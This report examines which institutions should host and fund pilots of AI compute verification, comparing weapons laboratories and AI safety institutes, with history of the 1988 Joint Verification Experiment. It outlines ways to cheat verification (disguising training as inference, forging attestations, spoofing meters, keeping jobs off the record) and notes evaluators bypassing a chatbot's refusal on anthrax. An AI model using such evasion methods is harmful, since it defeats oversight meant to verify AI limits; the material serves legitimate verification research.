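# Which institutions should host and fund AI verification pilots

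## What an AI verification pilot needs from its host and funder

AI verification means checking a claim about AI development or use with evidence that does not depend on trusting whoever makes the claim. A typical claim is that a group of servers ran only inference, and no training, during one month. Inference is the use of a finished AI model, for example to answer a customer's question, and training is the computation that builds a model or makes it more capable. The prover runs the servers and makes the claim, and the verifier decides whether to believe it.

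An AI verification pilot is a trial of a verification system on real hardware before any agreement depends on it. A system that looks sound on paper can still fail when it runs alongside real workloads or when skilled people try to cheat it. A pilot therefore needs a building, servers, people to attack the system, and money. One institution can rarely provide all of these credibly, and the choice of institutions affects whether outsiders will believe the result.

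### Why distrustful parties want checkable claims

Rivals can both want a limit and still fail to agree on one. Suppose two AI companies would each rather see both slow down than both race. Each still does best by racing while the other slows, and neither can see into the other's data centers, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) similarly argues that governments may be unable to make deals they would otherwise like if they have no way to detect cheating. It gives an example from toward the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic arms control options and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces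 Treaty of 1987 possible.

The AI industry's demand for such tools became public on 28 July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By August, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, counted over 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies officially endorsed the letter.

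Frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves, but did not ask any company to slow down now. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints their reasoning that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The request names no particular tool, but it seems fair to interpret it as a call for AI verification, since experts whom Nolan cites say the labs want neutral, government-backed help that can confirm a slowdown is real and hold every company to the same rules.

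In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to coordinate (New York State Assembly, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Amodei treats this as the main step toward making pacing commitments verifiable. The arrangement suits a company that invites evaluators in, but between rival states it seems to invite spying. Harack and colleagues doubt that checks by personnel are enough to verify an agreement, both because of this security problem and because human inspectors are unreliable.

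Some restraint needs no new technology. The Institute for Progress thinks the threat of legal action may already be enough inside the United States. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, accepts that even one US developer could slow the field considerably by acting alone. This concession carries some weight because Milton heads Amodo, a Sheffield engineering company that builds verification hardware, and so has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. The case for AI verification is strongest for targeted limits between countries. The Institute for Progress argues that governments wanting a reliable deal today would have to rely on mass inspections or shut down data centers, which could turn a limit on one dangerous activity into a halt to nearly everything.

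Secrecy makes the technical problem hard. An inspector with free access to a data center could learn a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its customers' data and perhaps military secrets. A prover may therefore refuse an inspection even if it is keeping every promise. Engineers try to solve this with an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail.

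### One pilot from claim to published result

In a pilot testing the claim that two racks of servers ran only inference during March, the test authority, which sets the test plan and decides what counts as a pass, first has to define "only inference" in measurable terms. Fine-tuning, a short burst of extra training, clearly violates the claim. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time generating answers, which can look like inference from outside. The wording of the claim determines which instruments are installed, what evidence leaves the building and what an attacker has to fake. Other claims need other instruments. Two examples from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* are that the servers run one specific model which has passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data.

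The builder, the team that designs the verification system, then installs it. Power meters can hint at what kind of work a server is doing. Some chips can provide attestation, a signed statement about what hardware and software they are running. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya prefers network taps for rival states. These are simple devices on the cables that take a fingerprint of all the traffic. They are attractive partly because they could be ready sooner. Harack and colleagues estimate that devices outside the AI chip might need only several months of focused work, whereas a new mechanism inside the chip would need years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. But retrofitting requires outsiders to open racks and cut into live cabling, which is a lot to ask of a data center with paying customers.

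During March the operator, who runs the servers from day to day, carries on with normal work. In Cankaya's design, each tap turns the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short string that changes if any part of the data changes and cannot feasibly be turned back into the data. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator stores the full records but can no longer alter them unnoticed, because an altered record would not match the hash the verifier already holds.

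In April the verifier picks some records at random. The prover loads the full versions into a sealed computer with no outside connection. In a step called recomputation, the computer repeats the sampled jobs to check whether the results match. It then releases the agreed answer.

A small sample can go a long way. If a fraction *f* of the recorded jobs breaks the rule, and the verifier checks *n* jobs at random, the chance of catching at least one is

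1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If one job in a thousand is forbidden, 3,000 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The formula assumes that every job leaves a record and that recomputing a forbidden job reveals it as forbidden, so a sensible cheater will try to keep jobs off the record or disguise them. Cankaya also argues that detection need not be perfect. Drawing on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, the paper treats cheating as unattractive once the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. A moderate chance of exposure might be enough to deter states that would lose a treaty and face a rival's response, but it might not be if the prize is a decisive lead in AI.

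False alarms are the less obvious problem. A mismatch can come from cheating, from a stray cosmic ray that flips a bit, or from a fault in the checking software, and the parties can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even one false alarm per million would produce several accusations daily. The agreement collapses if the parties treat each one as a violation, but a cheater can go unnoticed if they get used to dismissing them. A pilot therefore needs a long run of ordinary work without cheating as well as an attack, which is a reason to prefer a host with live users over one with a few demonstration servers.

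The funder also pays a red team to cheat or break the system. Its members might disguise training as inference, forge attestations, feed false readings to the power meters, or swap components by hand. The plan for Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* includes most of these attacks. The host institute writes the test plan, and Lucid, as the builder, does not review it in advance. Cankaya points out that a real cheater could rehearse in secret on a replica of the equipment. A fair test would give the red team the same advantage, so the funder has to buy duplicates of some of the hardware.

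Finally, the test authority releases the results. The parties need to agree before the attack begins on how results will be published, including failures, because afterwards each of them knows what it stands to lose. A short delay while the builder repairs a dangerous flaw seems reasonable. But if a party could withhold the finding altogether, readers couldn't tell a system that withstood the attack from one whose failure was never published.

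### The separate jobs in a pilot

The pilot takes place on the host's premises and under its rules. The host may also be the operator, though a university that rents space in a commercial data center would be a host without full control of its machines. The builder, red team and test authority each have a distinct job in the sequence above. The funder provides money or an in-kind contribution of hardware, computing time or staff. Observers don't run any part of the pilot. A foreign ministry might send one to judge whether its government could accept the method in a later agreement.

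Someone who asks who should host a pilot may be asking whose building to use, whose law will govern visitors, who will attack the system, or whose signature on the final report would persuade a sceptic. The best answer to one of these questions is often a poor answer to another. For example, a chip vendor is well placed to advise the builder because it knows its own hardware better than anyone, but its judgement of the result would be open to doubt.

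Some jobs can safely be combined. A host can usually operate its own servers, and it can act as test authority if it has no stake in the system under test. Other combinations undermine the evidence. A builder who writes the test plan can steer the attack away from known weak points without lying, and a prover who is also the only funder can end the project just before the red team starts. The Institute for Progress proposes an AI Verification Consortium to coordinate much of this work, but the jobs in each pilot would still need to be assigned.

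### Four tests for an institution

Technical depth is the ability of an institution's own staff to do the job on current AI hardware. A red team needs a lot of it. Milton thinks that serious attacks on these systems require the offensive skills of a nation state, and the Institute for Progress wants US intelligence agencies to help attack a verifiable data center. Institutions with those skills tend to be closed to outsiders, so those that score well on technical depth often score poorly on secrecy.

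Perceived independence is the degree to which outsiders believe that an institution has no motive or boss that would push it toward a particular result. This perception matters as much as actual independence, because a sound result cannot support an agreement if nobody believes it.

Classification constraints are the secrecy rules that limit who may enter a site, what equipment may go in and out, and what staff may publish. They apply even when everyone involved is honest and willing to cooperate.

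International acceptability is a rival government's willingness to take part and rely on the outcome. It differs from independence, since a public institute in London might be wholly independent of the AI companies and still be unacceptable in Beijing because of the state it belongs to. Cankaya assumes that each side distrusts every processor it did not make, and considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist their own governments. A host for a trial under these conditions would have to let both sides bring their own devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a network tap that does not require a processor both sides trust. If that design works, the origin of the chips becomes less of an obstacle, though someone would still have to guard the room where the equipment is kept.

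A funder can answer the questions in the table by reading a statute, a contract or a visitor policy. General impressions of an institution's character are of little use. Some of the example failings might belong in the other column for a different pilot.

| Test | Questions to ask | A failing that rules a host out | A failing that lowers its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | Which AI servers are on site now? How many staff have worked on their firmware? May the red team open them? | Nobody may touch the servers physically | The servers are a generation old |
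| Perceived independence | Who can dismiss the director? Who pays for the institution's other work? Who can block publication? | The prover or the builder can stop the release of results | A company with an interest in the result pays a small share of the budget |
| Classification constraints | Whose nationals may enter, and after how long a wait? May visitors take their equipment home? Who reviews reports? | The law bars a party that has to be present | Reviewers may take 60 days and remove only details on an agreed list |
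| International acceptability | Would the rival government send engineers? May each side inspect the other's devices? | A necessary party refuses to come | A necessary party asks for extra observers or a second site |

A failing rules a host out if it defeats the purpose of the pilot and cannot be fixed with money, time or a different division of jobs. Any other failing lowers the host's rank. A funder can replace old servers, although the Institute for Progress puts the price of a single state-of-the-art AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it cannot change a law against foreign visitors. Unsuitable hosts should be excluded before the rest are ranked, because averaging the four tests would let superb engineering compensate for a ministry's power to block publication of the pilot's report.

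Whether a shortcoming disqualifies an institution also depends on the role it would play. A weapons laboratory that cannot admit Chinese engineers cannot host a trial with China, but it might still lend staff to the red team at another institution's site if its rules let them describe what they found.

### From bench prototype to joint trial

A pilot's purpose changes as the technology matures, and so does the weight of each of the four tests. In a bench prototype, a small team finds out whether one component works at all. Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, for example, covers erasing a server's memory and proving it, which helps to show that no undeclared work is hidden there. From tests on Nvidia H200 chips, the company estimated that a full wipe would take about 24 hours on a newer GB200 unit, because writing to disk is slow, and about 43 minutes if permanent storage is excluded. *De-risking Interconnect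 Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on the bandwidth between chips separated training from inference. Work like this needs hardware, competent engineers and tolerance for failure. Independence hardly matters yet, since other engineers can repeat the measurements.

An attacked pilot runs a whole system on working servers with real jobs and lets outsiders try to break it, under publication rules that the parties agreed beforehand. Lucid uses the term in this sense and calls it one rung on a ladder. Perceived independence is decisive at this stage because the pilot produces a judgement that other people have to believe. A system that survives on a few servers may still not scale to a hundred thousand chips, and its survival reveals nothing about servers that the prover never declared, which have to be found through satellites, supply-chain records and intelligence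 agencies.

In a joint trial, rivals test the system on each other, and each may act as both prover and verifier. Milton models this on the Joint Verification Experiment, which the United States and the Soviet Union ran for nuclear testing. Milton also cites mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. Because no rival took part, the British exercises were closer to an attacked pilot.

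The Institute for Progress suggests an intermediate option, a contest in which AI companies or national AI institutes each receive a small cluster, sign mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. This would give people practice at adversarial work, but the stakes would be far lower than in a real agreement because contestants would risk losing a prize rather than a secret.

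Classification constraints or a lack of international acceptability can end a joint trial before it starts. A bench prototype may never run into either problem, but ignoring them early on would still be a mistake. If builders develop a system in a building that rivals cannot enter, they will later have to move it, reinstall it and persuade the other side that nobody tampered with it on the way.

### The size of the field

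Very few people can do this work now. In August 2026 Milton estimated that about 15 full-time engineers worked on AI verification worldwide, in fewer than a dozen projects, of which fewer than three had more than five full-time staff. The same month, the Institute for Progress gave a figure of "barely 50 people", which it called optimistic.

The two figures probably count different things. Milton counts only engineers who work exclusively on verification. A total for people "working on" technical AI verification can also include researchers who write about it, part-timers and specialists in neighbouring subjects. The definition makes a large difference in a field this small. The paper by Harack and colleagues alone has 27 authors, many of them at universities and policy institutes. Both estimates also come from advocates of more spending on the subject, and a low number helps their case.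 Even if the higher figure is right, a funder would be choosing from fewer people than many secondary schools employ.

The lower figure matters more for a host, because a pilot needs people who can install and repair equipment. A second or third serious pilot would compete with the existing ones for the same engineers, and money alone will not change that within a few months. The shortage also affects independence. Red team members from inside the field are likely to know the builder and may hope to work there next year. Recruits from chip security, data center networking or government cyber agencies would have fewer such ties, but they would need time to learn how AI workloads behave before their attacks were a useful test.

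## Nuclear weapons laboratories as hosts

AI verification is short of engineers who can build monitoring equipment and then try to defeat it. Nuclear weapons laboratories have employed such people for decades. In the United States, Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia designs most of the weapon's other parts. Britain's equivalent is the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) at Aldermaston, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence.

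The American laboratories have somewhat different strengths, according to the National Academies' *MDV at the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (MDV stands for monitoring, detection and verification). Sandia develops tags and seals for arms control treaties and tests them in exercises with foreign partners. Los Alamos concentrates on authenticating and protecting data. Livermore is strong in detecting underground explosions, and its staff have supported inspection teams in Iraq and North Korea.

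Russia's counterparts are the institutes VNIIEF, VNIITF and VNIIA. *Verification of Nuclear Arms Reductions* (Pregenzer and Dreicer, 2009), presented on behalf of Sandia and Livermore, lists all three as Sandia's partners, along with AWE and Fudan University in Shanghai. The list does not include the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. An exchange between American and Chinese laboratories in the 1990s ended amid US accusations of nuclear espionage, so a pilot with China would have much less past cooperation to build on than one with Russia.

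### The Joint Verification Experiment

The best evidence that weapons laboratories can host a trial between rivals comes from 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to cap underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, and in 1976 to apply the same cap to peaceful nuclear explosions. Neither treaty entered into force until 1990 because of doubts about verification (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), although both countries had observed them since 1977 (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

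The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers run a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and they calculate the yield from how fast the intact length shrinks. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The State of the Laboratory* (1989) puts the accuracy within 30% for fairly conventional explosions. A 150-kiloton test could read from 105 to 195, so a reading slightly above 150 would not prove that the test had exceeded 150. The White House still considered this the most accurate technique available, and said in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988) that it hoped the experiment would persuade the Soviet Union to accept its routine use.

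Weapons scientists did much of the work on both sides. In 1987 the US and Soviet governments sent senior laboratory specialists to Geneva to help the diplomats (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*). A former Livermore employee, Robert Barker, led the US delegation, and most of its technical advisers came from Los Alamos and Livermore. Livermore credits the Soviets with proposing a joint experiment, but the White House called it a US initiative. The foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988 (James Martin Center, *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*).

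Preparation had started well before the signing. Each delegation toured the other's test site in January. The United States then flew a 110,000-pound drill rig to the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, and later 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment, according to captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. American crews drilled the measurement holes at both sites because the Soviets said they lacked the capability. Nearly 150 Americans travelled to Semipalatinsk during the preparations.

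The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. At each, both countries measured the shock wave in two places. Instruments in the hole that held the bomb gave a reference value for the yield. Others went into a second hole about 11 metres away, where a real inspector would have to work. In the second hole, the Americans used CORRTEX, and the Soviets used a similar cable method and a series of switches that the shock wave tripped in turn. The two sides also exchanged data for estimating yield from distant seismic stations. This design let them check the proposed inspection method against a better measurement of the same explosion. An AI pilot likewise needs a trusted record of what the servers did, against which to score the verification system.

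Livermore reports that both yields fell between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Soviet news agency Tass gave the same range for Semipalatinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Monitors Soviet A-Test*. On the day of the second explosion, the White House announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988), although by Livermore's account several months of data analysis and exchanges of results were still to come. The announcement was therefore a political judgement by a party that had favoured the method from the start, and a pilot's test authority should not judge a method this way.

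The experiment did what its sponsors wanted. Negotiators agreed on language for the protocol on peaceful explosions in November 1988. The weapons-test treaty and its new protocol entered into force on 11 December 1990, after a Senate vote of 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. The verification protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) allowed on-site shock-wave measurement of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. For standard tests, the inspectors' hole had to be 11 metres from the bomb, give or take two or three, matching the 1988 layout. The host country had to drill the hole with its own equipment, so the visitors no longer needed to bring a rig.

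The experiment's share of the credit is harder to judge. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the experiment's data key to entry into force, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes ratification to the experiment's success. But relations were already improving under Gorbachev, and in 1986 American and Soviet scientists outside the weapons laboratories had begun seismic monitoring near the test sites. The experiment also consisted of only two explosions, and nobody tried to cheat. It tested instruments and procedures while both sides cooperated, which is a much easier test than an attack by a red team.

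The most important feature of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment for choosing a host is that neither the American nor the Soviet laboratories had to be neutral. Each country was host and prover at one site and verifier at the other, and each could refuse the other any access that it was itself refused. The experiment therefore supports holding two pilots, one at Sandia and one at a Chinese or Russian site, rather than one at Sandia alone.

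### Making sure that equipment neither lies nor leaks

Inspectors can check whether a closed container holds a nuclear warhead by placing a radiation detector beside it, but the full reading would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. An information barrier prevents this by sending the reading to a small computer inside a shielded box. The computer compares the reading with an agreed rule, such as a minimum quantity of plutonium, or with a stored reading from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The box then shows a green or red light and erases the measurement.

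The inspector fears that the box will show green regardless of what is in the container, while the host fears that it hides a memory chip or a transmitter. Each side has grounds to suspect a box built by the other, so the design has to come with procedures that satisfy both.

The test-ban protocol shows how negotiators handled this for shock-wave equipment. The visiting country first submitted a sample set with its wiring diagrams, and the host had 45 days to approve it or object. Before a test it wanted to measure, the visitor delivered two identical sets of the main equipment in sealed containers. The host chose one set for use, added its own seals, and could examine the other for up to 30 days without the visitor present. The host randomly shuffled the cables and sensors from both sets before choosing which to use.

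The choice protects the host because the visitor cannot know which set will be opened. Suppose a visitor brings *k* identical devices, hides a transmitter in one, and the host uses one device and dismantles the rest. If inspection reliably finds transmitters, the doctored device escapes inspection with probability

1/*k*.

That is one half with two sets and one tenth with ten. The protocol also deterred cheating by letting the host inspect the used equipment for 30 days after the explosion.

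Other rules prevented the host from corrupting the measurement. The visitors ran their own equipment and could bring their own power supply. Both sides sealed the recording rooms whenever the visitors were absent, and removed the seals only in each other's presence. Seals of this kind carry a pattern that is very hard to reproduce, such as a random scatter of particles in plastic. Inspectors photograph the pattern and compare it later, which makes an intrusion hard to hide, although the seal can't prevent one.

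On each cable, the visitors installed a device that cut off any signal unrelated to the yield. The host supplied these devices from models both sides had approved. After the explosion, the two teams entered the recording room together. The visitors made two identical copies of the data, the host chose one, and the visitors kept only the other. Some of the thinking behind these limits dates from the experiment itself, since the National Archives' index of its records lists a preliminary evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device" and a memo on intrusiveness.

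### What carries over to a data center

| Laboratory skill | Use in an AI pilot | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among identical devices | The prover dismantles spare network taps | Well for simple devices, poorly for AI chips |
| Joint seals | Taps, cable trays and the recomputation computer | Well, except on servers that need frequent repair |
| Information barrier | A computer that repeats sampled jobs and releases pass or fail | The principle transfers, but the software is far more complex |
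| Cutting off unrelated signals | One-way links on the verifier's devices | Well |
| Radiation measurement | None | Not at all |

The main difficulty is the complexity of AI chips. An engineer can cut up a cable and see that it is only a cable, but an AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors or more. Opening a chip for inspection destroys it and does not show what the software on neighbouring chips does. This favours verification designs that rely on a few simple devices outside the chips, such as Cankaya's network taps, because laboratories know how to check simple devices.

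Differential fuzz testing can sometimes reveal tampering without anyone opening the device. It feeds the device large numbers of unusual inputs and looks for unexpected differences between its responses and those of a trusted device. Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists two papers on the method, from December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers apply it to sensors used in treaty verification, including radiation detectors. It could plausibly work on network taps too, since they also turn known inputs into predictable outputs, but a pilot would have to establish that.

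Another difference is that a warhead check may produce one answer, whereas an AI verification system would produce answers every day. Those answers would probably leak little. The 3,000 random checks in the earlier example would release at most 3,000 bits, or less than 400 bytes, which is negligible beside the size of a large model's weights. The much greater concern is that the equipment could pass information out through its timing, its power use or a hidden radio. Laboratory staff have long experience of looking for such leaks.

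Data centers are also busier than weapons stores. A warhead container can sit untouched for years, but technicians in a large cluster constantly replace failed parts, and each repair behind a seal would need a witness from the other side. Chips are harder to track than nuclear material, too, since they emit nothing comparable to its radiation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation.

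Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic, finding no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. With enough preparation, Baker argues, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those arms control has managed. That preparation includes developing secure, affordable inspection methods and setting up an incomplete early system that governments can later extend. Baker also notes that weaker nuclear systems repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and laboratory skills would not solve that problem for data centers either.

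### How classification bites

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates it, without an official having to classify it. Staff need a Q clearance to see it, and the background investigation can take many months. Foreigners can normally receive this information only under an agreement between governments, such as the one the United States and Britain made in 1958.

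A pilot on commercial AI servers does not need any of this information, but sharing a site with it creates problems. In a secure area, uncleared visitors need escorts, phones must stay outside, and equipment that has held classified data may never be allowed out. That last rule would prevent a procedure like the one in the test-ban protocol, in which the visiting side gets its instruments back and both sides can examine them.

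Limits on visitors apply even to unclassified work. The Energy Department reviews visits by foreign nationals, and approval for someone from China or Russia can take a long time. Congress went further in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which generally bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories unless the department grants a waiver. This nearly rules out a US weapons laboratory as host for a joint trial with China. Even with waivers, a pilot that depends on renewing one for each engineer could lose its Chinese participants at any time.

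Publication is the third constraint. Laboratory reviewers check papers and talks for classified content and export-controlled technology before release. In 1989 Livermore ran two journals, one for unclassified programmes and another for weapons research and other classified work. Officials might classify results from a pilot that began as unclassified work, for example if the red team found a flaw in a chip that US military agencies also used. Britain's Official Secrets Act gives AWE staff similar reasons for caution.

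A pilot could work around some of the problems caused by laboratory secrecy. Pregenzer and Dreicer describe an exchange between the United States and Russia, in force from 1994 to 2005, that covered warhead authentication and tamper-indicating devices and stayed at the level of "sensitive but unclassified". A pilot could also stay unclassified by using only commercial servers, synthetic customer data and an openly available model. The publication terms could require the pass-or-fail result to be released on a set date, however much reviewers change or remove the details, so that a missed date would alert outsiders.

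### Would outsiders believe the result?

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, funds the three American laboratories and can therefore influence their budgets, appointments and priorities. This did no harm in 1988, because nobody expected the laboratories to be impartial. But in an attacked pilot, outsiders would rely on the host's word, especially if the host was also the test authority.

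Ties to AI companies add a second conflict of interest, because a laboratory could have to judge claims made by its own partner. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank. A 2025 law also gave the Energy Department $150 million for its laboratories to create AI models in partnership with industry.

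CSIS also warns that if commercial AI work is placed close to nuclear work, a hacker who wants only a company's model could appear to be scouting nuclear systems, and the United States might respond far more severely than it would to ordinary industrial espionage. A similar mistake could happen in a pilot. If a Chinese network tap behaved strangely at a site in Nevada or New Mexico, security officers would have good reason to treat it as an attack on the weapons programme before anyone had checked for a fault.

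*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, strengthens the objection. It argues that existing US defense plans cannot by themselves protect the country against threats created with AI. It proposes that the weapons laboratories build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where AI agents would search for new threats and develop defenses, and it calls for closer partnerships with AI companies. It also recommends confidence-building measures and exploring international agreements on military AI. But if its plan went ahead, the laboratories would operate some of the computing that an AI agreement might limit. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably regard Los Alamos as a future prover, and so as a poor choice of referee.

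The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes test systems at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to hundreds of nodes, and calls them "a neutral platform" for attacking AI models. Some are open to outside researchers, while others hold controlled or classified data. The hardware comes from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras and several smaller companies, so the department may well be neutral between competing American vendors, but it does not claim to be neutral between the United States and China. A funder would have to ask what is available now, because the description predates the 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute and the Nvidia system it calls the latest uses Grace Hopper chips, which are a generation older than the GB200.

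Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center better addresses concerns about access. It helps technical and political experts from around the world use monitoring technology, and Pregenzer and Dreicer list among its facilities an outdoor test site, mock warhead storage in NATO bunkers and a sister center in Amman. A site like this, outside the secure area, avoids much of the trouble with escorts and equipment. However, the list dates from 2009, and the newer restrictions on visitors may also apply to a laboratory's outlying buildings. A funder should get a written legal opinion on this before paying for any hardware. No choice of building would resolve the independence objection, because the same agency would still pay the staff.

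Lending laboratory staff to a red team elsewhere deals with more of the problem. Their skill in finding hidden transmitters and defeating seals is hard to find outside the laboratories, although cyber agencies may be better at attacking software. The red team does not need to be neutral, because a motive to break the system is useful and a separate test authority can check whether each attack worked. Classification could still limit what the staff report.

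Political dependence is the one objection to hosting pilots at weapons laboratories that changing the building or the laboratory's role cannot remove. Under US–Russian cooperation, Russian military experts tested warhead-monitoring systems at a site in St Petersburg from 2005. A test of the complete system was planned for March 2009, but the programme ended in December 2008. In 2013 the Energy Department and its Russian counterpart celebrated the 25th anniversary of the Joint Verification Experiment together in Nevada. Neither government marked the 30th, although the scientists had stayed friends. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought that personal contact with American physicists had mattered more than the monitoring procedures, but such contact lasts only while governments permit the visits.

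### When a laboratory is a sound choice

A weapons laboratory is a good host for a bench prototype of seals, tamper detection or an information barrier, since independence matters little at that stage. It can also host an attacked pilot whose audience is the US government or its close allies, if the servers are in an unclassified building, the laboratory has no current partnership with the prover, and an outside body writes the test plan and controls publication. AWE could do the same for a British audience. It may also be the easier partner for an American laboratory because of the 1958 agreement, but that close relationship would make China trust both laboratories less.

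A laboratory makes sense as a host for a joint trial with a rival only if both governments provide comparable sites, admit the same number of visitors and grant the same rights to inspect equipment. US restrictions on visitors currently make this unlikely without high-level political backing like that given by Reagan and Gorbachev in 1988. Without that backing, a funder would do better to hire laboratory staff for the red team and put the servers somewhere else.

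Some warning signs would appear early. Visit approvals might come later than agreed, or rival engineers might be told to follow by video. The laboratory might ask to move the work into a secure area for convenience, or sign a new contract with the prover midway through the pilot. Reviewers might ask for deletions that were not on the agreed list. A single delay may be ordinary bureaucracy, but if the laboratory cannot give a firm date for fixing it, the funder should move the pilot while the equipment can still be removed.

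## AI safety institutes as hosts

Weapons laboratories are hard to accept as neutral judges because they answer to the agencies responsible for the weapons. An AI safety institute is also a government body, but its purpose is to test advanced AI, and it already deals regularly with the companies whose servers a pilot would need. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists their main functions as research, testing and guidance for industry.

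### Testing models and checking hardware

AI safety institutes test models by prompting them, which is very different from an inspection. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When it refused their various requests, they used a custom algorithm. UK AISI's American counterpart worked with Scale AI on a set of 600 chemistry questions to measure how much a model helps with tasks that could be harmless or dangerous. Scale tried the questions on roughly 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in most cases the models answered even when they had recognized a possible harmful use.

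Companies grant the access for such tests voluntarily, and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The access is also shallow, because developers generally let evaluators put questions to a model and read its answers, but not inspect the training data, algorithms or weights (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*).

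These tests measure what a finished model can do, but they can't establish what a company has run on its servers, because the company chooses which model to hand over and the testers never enter the data center. A company could pass every test while training another model it hasn't declared.

The work also calls for different skills. People who are good at getting around chatbots' safeguards may never have opened a server or examined its firmware. But they understand how AI workloads behave, which recruits from other security fields would have to learn. Disguising a training run as inference is largely a machine learning problem, so UK AISI's staff could probably attempt it well.

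### What the British and American institutes can offer

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI remains part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department.

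The US center's mandate matters more for a pilot than its name. NIST (2025) described the renamed center as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists two further duties from 2025: coordinating with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask how a body with the last duty would judge a claim by an American company. The latest name change does not seem to have altered the center's basic job, since ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still describes it as assessing the safety of new AI products.

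| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, by the AI Security Institute's own count | ABC News calls it tiny and reports departures |
| Annual budget | About $80 million before the October 2026 increase | $10 million |
| Legal powers | Companies cooperate voluntarily | Companies cooperate voluntarily |
| Access | Some unreleased models | Tests under voluntary agreements with developers |
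| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director who also heads NIST |

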